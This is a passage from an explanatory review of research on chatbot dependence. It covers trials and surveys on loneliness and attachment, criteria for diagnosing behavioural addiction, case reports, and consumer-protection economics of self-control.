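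Addiction researchers distinguish between *liking* something and *wanting* it, because an addicted person may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in chatbot users and classified 23 percent of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", meaning they became sadder when conversations ended even as they liked the chatbot less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cool one, and for every 11 when the warm version was combined with personal conversations.

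The 23 percent figure measures "wanting" by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and it includes people who used the cool versions. Participants could be counted without losing control of their use or suffering harm in daily life, so the figure is not a rate of addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The comparison between warm and cool versions is better evidence because the study randomly assigned participants to them. It suggests that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment within a month without making people any better off.

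### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues in which talking to an AI companion made people less lonely. It helped more than watching YouTube videos or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The relief returned with daily use over a week but did not build up from one session to the next.

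In a six-week trial, college students who used an AI companion designed for wellness reported less loneliness, better emotional and general well-being, and a stronger connection to their university than students without the app. The comparison group got nothing in its place, so some of the improvement may have come from the students' expectations. The results also may not apply to companion apps that earn more when people stay longer.

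Human contact may still work better. De Freitas cites a 2026 trial by Li and colleagues in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a supportive chatbot. He points out that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to users who are becoming attached, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

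These benefits are compatible with the trials that found no lasting effect, because a person can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely a month later. That relief has some value, especially for someone with nobody else to talk to at that moment, but it may also keep people coming back.

### Studies that followed users for about a year

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later, when 108, about a quarter, had stopped using it. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and they later used it more for companionship.

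Continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The link was very weak. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intensive was indirectly associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which is appealing in the short term but lacks what people need for lasting emotional health.

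Zhang and colleagues suggest that time with the chatbot displaces time with people. That is plausible, but they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured final well-being, so they can't tell whether people saw less of their friends because of the chatbot or turned to it because they were seeing less of their friends. About 63 percent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the team recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for any they had not measured.

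Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and their results depended on how they measured loneliness. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people felt, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The broader measure was more stable, so the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is probably better than the evidence for the reverse. In PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the two researchers urged caution because their analysis was exploratory.

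A team at Aalto University in Finland compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people over time. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that Replika users wrote more and more about their relationships, but that their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. Replika may not have caused these differences, although HIIT describes the work as one of the first long-term causal studies of its kind. The team also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. If a breakup led someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts, matching that person with a similar Reddit user might not account for the breakup's effect.

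The table puts the findings of benefit and harm next to each other.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in De Freitas | Up to a week | YouTube, journaling or a stranger | Brief relief, similar to talking to a stranger |
| Wellness app trial in De Freitas | 6 weeks | No app | Less loneliness, better well-being |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
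| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm or cool chatbot | No significant difference (0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, 0.04 for social health) |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | More or less daily use, not randomized | Slightly more loneliness with more use |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 months | More or less use, not randomized | Slightly lower well-being with continued use |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | More or less use, not randomized | More isolation on one measure, no significant effect on the other |

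The worse results come from studies in which people chose how much to use the chatbot. This may be because lonely people choose to use it more, or because harm appears only with longer or heavier use than researchers have asked of trial participants. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations from the studies so far.

### Heavy users in OpenAI's own data

A company can see how people use its chatbot without asking them. For the companion study to the MIT trial, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. The classifiers looked for 25 kinds of emotional signal, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

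Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The signals were concentrated in the top tenth, and an average across all users would hide the small number of people who showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also tracked power users over three months. Most showed little change or a decline in emotional signals, while a small group showed an increase. The researchers could not tell why from the data, since a user whose mother has just died and a user whose chatbot encourages attachment might both start to write more emotionally.

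Emotional conversation is an unreliable sign of dependence. A user who says loving things to ChatGPT may easily go a week without it, and one who never mentions a feeling may be unable to start an essay without its help. The rates also don't apply to ChatGPT as a whole, because in an earlier sample most signals were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. OpenAI staff led the study, which gave the team access to data that outsiders lack, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

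### What a small percentage means at a billion users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The company defined these as signs that someone had become attached to it at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, and measured how often they appeared in users' conversations. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably.

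Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its automated analysis had classified 2.9 percent of conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional, a category that included requests for advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of conversations. These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's share of users, because one person who talks to Claude every night could account for many conversations.

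If a chatbot has a billion weekly users, 0.15 percent of them is 1.5 million people. That estimate counts users flagged by the company's method, not patients. False positives can inflate estimates of rare conditions, and the problem is more severe here than in gaming surveys. If the method wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 ordinary users, about 1 million of the 1.5 million would be false alarms.

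The true number could also be higher. The method can only find people whose messages reveal their attachment, and a weekly figure leaves out people who show signs in other weeks. The count also excludes companion apps, which people use specifically for company. As with gaming surveys, interviews with a random sample of users would give a better estimate.

### Surveys of users

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 participants, a representative sample of British adults, whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third had done so in the past year, 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily, mostly with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey that De Freitas cites, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 13 percent used one every day. A third had chosen to talk to an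 AI companion instead of a person about something important or serious.

Those figures measure use, and a teenager who uses a companion every day may have no difficulty stopping. Other surveys come closer to measuring emotional reliance. De Freitas describes research in which Replika users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Strong attachment may therefore be much more common among users of companion apps, either because of how the apps work or who chooses them.

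Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. The survey appeared in an optional pop-up, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to respond.

In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote, without being asked about it specifically, that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Of all the students surveyed, 90 percent counted as lonely, compared with 53 percent in similar student populations. Nobody can know what would have happened to those 30 students without Replika. Nor can anyone know how users who blame a chatbot for ruining their lives would have fared without it, and it would be inconsistent to believe one group and dismiss the other.

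### Users' own accounts

People who say they are addicted to chatbots describe different experiences. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and identified three patterns:

- *Escapist role-play*: the person becomes absorbed in imaginary scenes and stories with chatbot characters.
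- *Pseudosocial companions*: the person treats the chatbot as a friend or partner.
- *Epistemic rabbit holes*: the person keeps asking questions, with each answer leading to another.

In all the patterns, users could get exactly what they wanted with very little effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. People reported that their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to quit. Several cases involved sexual content. The strategies people found helpful differed between patterns. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better for role-play.

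These patterns do not correspond one-to-one with the three forms of chatbot dependence. Someone may role-play compulsively without caring much about any one character. Someone who asks endless questions may seem to rely on the chatbot for thinking, but their complaint is that they cannot finish, whereas a student who hands over her homework wants to finish sooner.

Shen and colleagues present their results as evidence that chatbot addiction exists as a distinct phenomenon. The posts cannot establish this, because the team found them by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so nearly everyone in the sample was bound to describe something like addiction. People who used chatbots heavily and were content, or who quit without difficulty, had little reason to write such a post. The posts also cannot show how common the problem is, whether the writers would meet clinical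 criteria, or whether depression came before the chatbot use.

The accounts are still good evidence that some people struggle to stop, and they suggest what clinicians might ask about. A patient attached to one companion may need different help from one who stays up all night writing fantasy stories.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of Reddit, has similar limits. The researchers extracted 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven communities. Users described about as many benefits (11,245) as harms (10,852). Signs of disruption to daily life were more common when the chatbot acted as a coach (25 percent) or guardian (19 percent) than when it acted as a romantic partner. A coach might cause more disruption, but people may also look for a coach because their lives are already in disorder.

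Agarwal and colleagues inferred signs of addiction from the text of posts, using an adapted version of the components model from gaming research. They replaced tolerance with "attachment to chatbot", so an affectionate post could count as a sign of addiction. For the r/CharacterAI forum, they also used only popular posts, which may not describe typical use.

### Evidence of lasting impairment

None of these studies establishes that any form of chatbot dependence causes lasting functional impairment. The gaps in the evidence differ from one form to another.

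Fang and colleagues describe a "technology-dependent" pattern of heavy, unemotional use, in which people rely on a chatbot for thinking and ask it for advice, explanations and ideas. They suggest this could lead people to lose confidence in their own decisions, but they did not test it. They assembled the pattern from separate statistical links, so it may not describe any one person.

Better evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Learning less is a harm, but the experiment did not show that the loss lasted or that anyone found it hard to stop using the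 chatbot.

Emotional reliance has the most evidence. The trial by Kirk and colleagues indicates that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment, and the year-long studies link continued use to slightly lower well-being and less time with other people. But a small difference in average well-being does not establish impairment, because it could mean that nearly everyone is slightly worse off or that a few people are much worse off and the rest are fine. Psychiatric care would be needed mainly in the second case.

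Users describe serious harm most directly when they describe compulsive use, but trials have tested this form of use the least. After a week with ChatGPT, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 1.2 on a measure of problematic use, barely above the minimum of 1. A four-week trial of ordinary adults who chat for a few minutes a day is unlikely to include many people who cannot stop. Researchers could recruit people who seek help for their chatbot use, have clinicians interview them about their work, health and relationships, and follow up a year later, as Hong's team did with gamers.

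## Chatbot dependence as a clinical problem

Doctors can help someone who cannot stop using a chatbot without first deciding whether the person has an addiction. Researchers need more evidence to add a new addiction to the diagnostic manuals, and two groups have published criteria for deciding when there is enough. Both sets of criteria predate ChatGPT. Joël Billieux, a psychologist at the University of Lausanne, worked on both and later co-wrote the best-known critique of "ChatGPT addiction".

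### Clinical relevance, theory and mechanism

Besides gambling disorder and gaming disorder, ICD-11 has a residual code, 6C5Y, for "other specified" disorders due to addictive behaviors, but it does not say which behaviors belong there or what criteria they must meet. In 2020, Brand, Rumpf and colleagues, in *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, proposed rules for using the code. The person must first fit the definition of gaming disorder, with the other behavior in place of gaming. Research on the behavior must then meet three criteria:

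1. *Clinical relevance*: several studies, including some of people who sought treatment, show that the behavior impairs daily life. The impairment must come from this behavior and not from something else, such as a manic episode.
2. *Theory*: theories of addiction explain the behavior best. If they don't, it may be an impulse-control or obsessive-compulsive disorder.
3. *Mechanism*: studies by different teams, using different methods, find the same psychological processes as in other addictions, such as craving in response to cues.

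Brand and colleagues applied their criteria to three behaviors. They concluded that problematic pornography use and compulsive shopping could qualify. They thought social media use might too, but found its effects on daily life less well documented, even though researchers had studied it for years.

They also warned that a handful of studies using a new questionnaire would not be enough to call a behavior an addictive disorder. Much of the research on chatbot addiction consists of such studies.

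### How researchers built the addiction scales

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) found at least seven questionnaires on such use. Researchers adapted many of them from scales for other technologies or from psychiatric criteria. The table describes five, based on Vasiliu's paper and the review by Dagnino and colleagues.

| Scale | Where the questions came from | What they ask about |
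|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | The DSM's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder | Preoccupation, loss of control, impairment |
| Generative AI Addiction scale | A scale for addiction to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app | Compulsive use, preoccupation, impairment |
| AI dependence scale for adolescents | Smartphone addiction scales | Symptoms of smartphone addiction, reworded for AI |
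| AI Chatbot Dependence scale | Earlier scales for AI and other technologies, plus interviews | Reliance, and discomfort without the chatbot |
| Dependence on AI scale | DSM-5 criteria for compulsive behaviors and dependence | Feeling vulnerable, worry about performance, keeping up an image, seeking approval, fear of becoming obsolete |

Another study borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

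The last scale in the table measures something far from dependence, since none of its five themes is losing control or being harmed. An accountant who fears that colleagues with better AI skills will replace her could score high while hardly using a chatbot. Five other studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review used this scale. A different questionnaire's section on "functional dependence" mostly measures whether people trust the chatbot's answers.

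Vasiliu and Dagnino et al. warn that borrowed criteria make the argument circular, a problem that also arose when psychiatrists modeled the gambling criteria on those for drugs. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* adds that scales adapted from internet or phone dependence may give unreliable results, because those habits also involve social media and games.

These questionnaires can produce high rates. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17 percent were dependent on AI at first and 24 percent a semester later. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33 percent showed addictive patterns. Screening errors can inflate such figures, as they do for gaming, and none of these figures is a rate of diagnosed illness.

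### The critique of "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues had counted at least four ChatGPT addiction scales by early 2025, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They saw a familiar pattern in which a new technology spreads quickly, causes a moral panic, and leads researchers to describe ordinary use as a disease. In their view, calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and chatbot research had not provided it. They worried that the label would lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

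Some researchers take the opposite view. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes AI addiction as "widely regarded as an emerging subtype of behavioral addiction", with impairment as one of its features. Shen and colleagues replied to the critique by agreeing that overpathologizing is a danger but arguing that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people. They offered the Reddit posts they had collected as evidence, although they had not examined any of the people who wrote them.

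Surveys have also linked compulsive use to trouble in daily life. In the Zimbabwean survey, 66 percent of students reported failed attempts to cut down, and those with higher addiction scores did worse academically. Among 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam, compulsive use was associated with anxiety, burnout and poor sleep. In both surveys, the problems could also be a cause of the compulsive use.

Clinicians have described a few patients in more detail. Vasiliu reports on a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to role-play with a character based on an idol he admired. He ended up with five virtual lovers, all versions of her, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and gave up romantic themes, and gradually improved over the next ten days.

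*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She was caring for a sick two-year-old, felt distant from her husband and was under pressure to return to work. She began asking a chatbot for emotional support, and over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. The chatbot's replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. She developed paranoid psychosis, and her work declined.

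Some people's chatbot use has accompanied serious impairment. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues' criticism still applies to the research as a whole, because two case reports and some surveys are not the robust evidence they asked for. Research on chatbots also does not yet meet Brand and colleagues' first criterion, which requires several studies, including some of patients, showing that the behavior itself causes the impairment.

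The second criterion is harder to judge. Treuer and Incze apply I-PACE, a theory Brand helped develop. It holds that a vulnerable person learns that an online activity relieves bad feelings, returns to it more often, and finds it harder to resist. This describes the software developer's early use well. But I-PACE is meant to cover many online activities, so we would expect it to describe chatbot use too. Vasiliu mentions a rival explanation, in which people go online to make up for something missing in their lives. To meet the criterion, researchers would have to show that addiction theory predicts who develops problems better than such rivals do.

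Evidence for the third criterion is only beginning to appear. In a viewpoint paper, Yankouskaya and colleagues argue, without reporting an experiment, that ChatGPT's instant, personal replies can lead to tolerance and conflict with daily life. Vasiliu describes a hypothesis, based on a literature review, that unpredictable replies and notifications raise dopamine. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites an experiment in which young adults in Bogotá, under certain conditions, found AI tools more rewarding than money. The trial that separated wanting a chatbot from liking it is also relevant to mechanism. This work justifies more studies, but Brand and colleagues would want similar results from several teams, including results from people whose use is out of control.

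### Coping, willing choice and other exclusions

The other test is stricter about what does not count. Kardefelt-Winther et al. (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, define behavioral addiction as repeated behavior that causes significant impairment or distress and persists over time. They originally excluded a behavior if:

1. an underlying disorder, such as depression, explains it better;
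2. the person willingly chooses an activity that causes the impairment, as a top athlete might;
3. the person is intensely involved for a long time but has no significant impairment or distress;
4. the behavior is a way of coping.

In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, Griffiths (2017) objected that hardly any drug users would count as addicts under these rules, because most people choose their first drink, and many people with alcoholism drink to cope or have another disorder.

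The group accepted part of this objection. In *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0*, Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017) narrowed the fourth exclusion to temporary coping that is "an expected response to common stressors or losses". They kept the second exclusion but explained that behavior is no longer a willing choice once the person has lost control of it. They wanted clinicians to assess each child individually, because children of the same age differ in how well they can control their behavior.

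The revised version is better because it no longer excludes people whose way of coping has become a lasting problem. WHO's supporters had made the same argument about gaming.

The first exclusion matters a great deal for chatbots because many adolescents who score high for dependence may have been depressed or anxious first. In the study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or for company accounted for part of the link, while using it for fun or as a tool did not. However, the study covered only a semester, and a pattern across thousands of adolescents doesn't rule out that a chatbot made some of them worse.

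The software developer's case is difficult for the same reason. Psychosis may explain her final months better than addiction does, and Treuer and Incze acknowledge that people with emerging psychosis may seek out chatbots. But she was already using one for hours a day before the delusion developed.

The other exclusions rule out many of the people whom a questionnaire might flag. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every night for two months after his divorce would be excluded because he is coping with a common loss. A student who gets ChatGPT to write all her essays and then fails an exam has harmed herself, but her use is a choice unless she has tried to stop and can't. For the same reason, the definition would exclude most reliance on chatbots for thinking and making decisions.

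An individual chatbot user could meet Kardefelt-Winther et al.'s definition today, but no patient, however ill, can satisfy Brand et al.'s criteria, because those depend on the state of research.

### Two heavy users

A retired teacher might talk to a companion chatbot for four hours every evening and still sleep well, have lunch with her sister on Sundays and sing in a choir. If the app went down for a week, she would miss it and read detective novels instead.

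She can control her use of the chatbot, and it has not displaced the rest of her life. She fails the first step of Brand and colleagues' test, and Kardefelt-Winther et al.'s third exclusion describes her. An addiction questionnaire might still flag her, because she thinks about the chatbot during the day, uses it to cheer herself up and would be sad to lose it. If she mentions it to her doctor, he has no reason to treat her, though he could reasonably ask again in a year whether she is still seeing her sister.

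The second user is a 28-year-old man who role-plays with chatbot characters until four in the morning. He has lost his job for being late, and his friends have stopped inviting him out. He hates what the app is doing to him and has deleted it six times over 14 months, but he reinstalled it within days each time.

He has all three features of gaming disorder, with chatbots in place of games, and he is severely impaired. He has tried to quit six times, so it is hard to call this a willing choice, and the problem has lasted 14 months, which is a long time for temporary coping. A psychiatrist would still need to know whether he was depressed before it began. If treatment lifts his mood and he still stays up until four, the case for an addiction is much stronger.

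The teacher spends twice as long with her chatbot as the man with five virtual lovers did, yet he needed help and she doesn't.

### Allen Frances and the professional associations

Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the development of the DSM-IV, warns that chatbot dependence is dangerous in *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). He compares free chatbots to the free samples a drug dealer hands out at a schoolyard. He writes that some users lose their relationships and their grip on reality, and that the risk of dependence makes chatbot therapy or companionship a bad idea for anyone under 18. But he thinks it is "far too early" to add chatbot addiction or chatbot-induced psychosis to the DSM or ICD, because there are so few systematic studies.

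These views are consistent, since people can recognize a danger before they know how to classify the harm. Frances is also wary of new diagnoses in general. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), he opposes a DSM-6 because he believes earlier expansions led to overdiagnosis and took scarce resources from people with severe mental illness.

Some of his warnings go further than the evidence. He calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong", which nobody could have known after three years of widespread use. He also says that users who were angry about a version of ChatGPT designed to reduce dependence were addicts in withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* allows for withdrawal too, but points out that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly removes or worsens a service people rely on, and that this may be a consumer-protection issue.

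Griffiths has studied behavioral addictions for four decades and is much more willing than Frances to use the term, but he is also cautious about new diagnoses. In Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?*, he predicts that gaming will be the only new behavioral addiction in the next DSM. He considers most research on social media, shopping and exercise too weak, and sees no sense in listing a disorder without evidence of an effective treatment. Chatbot dependence is far from meeting these standards.

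Professional associations have focused more on safeguards and everyday practice. The American Psychiatric Association (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 members, and 78 percent supported age restrictions for AI chatbots. The American Psychological Association, a separate organization, surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists in April 2026. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second* reports that 77 percent had patients who used AI, and that dependence was among the harms psychologists worried about. In June the association published a guide that advises patients to limit their use so it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026).

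### What clinicians can do without a new diagnosis

The simplest step is to ask patients about their chatbot use. Treuer and Incze suggest asking how long patients spend with a chatbot, what it means to them, whether it keeps them up at night or takes the place of other people, and whether they have developed unusual beliefs about it. They advise against sounding judgmental, since many people get real support from chatbots. Frances would make such questions a standard part of assessing anyone whose symptoms are new or getting worse. A clinician who suspects compulsive use should also ask whether the patient has tried and failed to stop, because this can't be inferred from hours of use.

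Treatment is more uncertain. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use and suggests that cognitive behavioral therapy, which is used for other behavioral addictions, might also help. At a June 2026 conference, a speaker named Chan advised clinicians to treat underlying conditions in the usual way, help patients set boundaries, and reduce or stop harmful use, according to HMP Global Learning Network. No drug is indicated for AI-related conditions. Some therapists already treat patients as if they had an addiction, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), which summarizes New York Times interviews with more than 100 clinicians.

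The software developer received antipsychotic medication, help with sleep, psychotherapy and an explanation of how AI works, and she also used the chatbot less. Her symptoms went away over several weeks, but because she had all these treatments together, it is unclear how much using the chatbot less contributed. The man with the virtual lovers improved without giving up ChatGPT, which suggests that abstinence may not always be necessary.

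Clinicians who use ICD-11 could also consider its residual code, 6C5Y. Potenza (2025) discusses it in *Online Behavioral Addictions* as a possible code for problematic social media use. The patient would still need to fit the wider group of disorders due to addictive behaviors, which Naomi Fineberg, writing in Stein and colleagues, describes as clinically significant syndromes with distress or dysfunction. The 28-year-old would fit that description, unlike the retired teacher.

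Whether to use code 6C5Y for him is a matter of judgment. ICD-11 doesn't list chatbot use under the code, but it doesn't list any other behavior there either. By Brand and colleagues' criteria, there is too little evidence on chatbots to justify using it. A cautious psychiatrist could instead diagnose his depression or insomnia, if he has either, and describe the chatbot use in his notes. Chan recommended recording AI use and how symptoms change with it. Such notes would help researchers find the patients they need to study to meet Brand and colleagues' first criterion. American clinicians cannot bill under 6C5Y because it isn't an ICD-10 code.

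### What a diagnosis would bring and what it would cost

A diagnosis would most help patients who have no other disorder. If the 28-year-old were not depressed, his insurer might not pay for treatment because he would have no recognized condition. An official name could also help people recognize their own problem. Nathan Carroll, a psychiatrist who favors recognizing gaming disorder as an addiction, told Live Science that many people with an addiction don't see it in themselves.

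Gullo, Wood and Saunders accept that identifying new behavioral addictions can benefit public health, provided treatment improves outcomes. Until a trial shows that some therapy works for compulsive chatbot use, a diagnosis would get people into care but give clinicians little specific to offer them.

A formal diagnosis would give researchers a common definition in place of seven or more questionnaires. But they could settle on the wrong one, as critics thought had happened with the DSM-5's nine criteria for gaming. A definition of chatbot addiction written now would probably borrow from the same list. Vasiliu's provisional framework avoids tolerance and withdrawal and is based on loss of control, impairment, continued use despite harm, and emotional reliance. Even this framework might miss someone who stays up all night asking a chatbot about history but has no emotional attachment to the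 chatbot.

With a billion users, there could be many false positives. Some people wrongly diagnosed would be lonely or housebound, and would be told that their main source of company was a symptom. Others might hide their chatbot use from a doctor who should know about it. Frances's worry about resources also applies, since a clinic that assesses thousands of contented users has less time for patients with psychosis.

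A diagnosis could also draw attention away from the product. If a feature of the app makes it harder for the 28-year-old to leave, treating him does not protect other users from that feature. Critics of the gambling industry say diagnosis has drawn attention away from the product there, but the games industry's resistance to a diagnosis suggests that this is not inevitable.

For now, the drawbacks of a formal diagnosis seem greater than the benefits. Someone who can't stop using a chatbot can already see a psychiatrist, who can treat their sleep and mood and help them cut down. Waiting does the most harm to people whose insurers won't pay without a specific diagnostic code, and nobody knows how many of them there are. A study could estimate the number by recruiting people seeking help for chatbot use and recording how many had no other diagnosis.

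## Chatbot dependence as a consumer-protection problem

Regulators can act on chatbot dependence before psychiatrists agree on a diagnosis, because consumer-protection law also covers healthy people, such as a driver who buys a used car with a false mileage reading. The two main reasons to apply it to chatbots are that a company may mislead people about its product and that people may use the product more than they want to.

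### Why people use more than they want

Economists often describe the second problem with a model of self-control that David Laibson set out in 1997. When people decide what to do now, they multiply future costs and benefits by a factor called β (beta). Someone with a β of 1 gives the future its full weight. Someone with a lower β ignores part of the cost:

ignored cost = (1 − β) × future cost

Suppose a woman is deciding at 11 p.m. whether to talk to a companion chatbot for another hour. The hour would give her 5 units of benefit now, but being tired at work tomorrow would do her 8 units of harm. If her β is 0.6, she weighs that harm as only 4.8, so the hour feels like a gain of 0.2 and she keeps talking. When the harm is counted in full, she loses 3. The 3.2 she ignored is an *internality*, harm that people do to their future selves and do not fully weigh when they choose.

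She would have chosen differently that morning, when the pleasure and the downside were both still in the future. She would have discounted both, so the hour would have looked like a loss of 1.8 (0.6 × 5 − 0.6 × 8). She therefore plans to go to bed at 11 but stays up. This change of mind distinguishes a self-control problem from a fondness for late nights, and it explains why she might want an app that locks her out.

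She would still choose well most of the time. She would rightly stay up for an hour worth 9 and go to bed if it were worth 4. She chooses badly only when the hour is worth between 4.8 and 8, so a ban on all late-night use would also take away some hours that were good for her.

### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 to measure self-control problems with phone use. An app recorded participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, with some participants getting both and some neither.

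In the first treatment, people earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than unpaid participants in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, since cutting back made it easier to use the apps less later.

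The second treatment gave people a tool for setting daily time limits for themselves, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the final weeks. Access to the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, although someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it.

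The researchers combined these results in a model that differs slightly from Laibson's. In place of β, it has a temptation term, γ (gamma), which makes each minute of use seem more valuable in the moment than it did in advance. Past use also builds up a habit:

next period's habit = ρ × (current habit + current use)

Here ρ (rho) is the share that carries over. If ρ were 0.5, someone with no habit who used the apps for 100 minutes would have a habit of 50 in the next period. If she then stopped completely, the habit would fall to 25 in the period after that. A stronger habit makes the apps more attractive, so giving in to temptation today also raises use later.

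Allcott and colleagues estimated that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 31 percent. That percentage is a share of time spent on the apps, not of people who are addicted. The estimated drop in minutes is more than twice the reduction they observed from the limits, and the difference depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build and fade.

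There are other reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had increased screen time, and the surveys had guided people through setting their limits. People spent about half of the time the limits saved on other apps. Gentzkow had also done litigation consulting for clients including Facebook, though the result did not favor the company.

People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It estimates the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. But it also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. These figures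 are a stronger argument for helping people cut back than for a ban.

### Repeating the experiment with chatbots

The 31 percent figure is for social media and browsers, and there is no good reason to assume that it also applies to chatbots. A similar experiment would have to measure:

- *actual use*, from records on phones and computers, with work separated from companionship;
- *planned use*, to compare what people intend a week ahead with what they do;
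- *demand for limits*, including whether people keep them and would pay for them;
- *persistence*, or whether people who are paid to cut back still use the chatbot less after the payments end;
- *substitution*, since people might switch to another chatbot, to social media or to seeing friends;
- *later costs*, such as lost sleep, less contact with other people or worse work without the chatbot.

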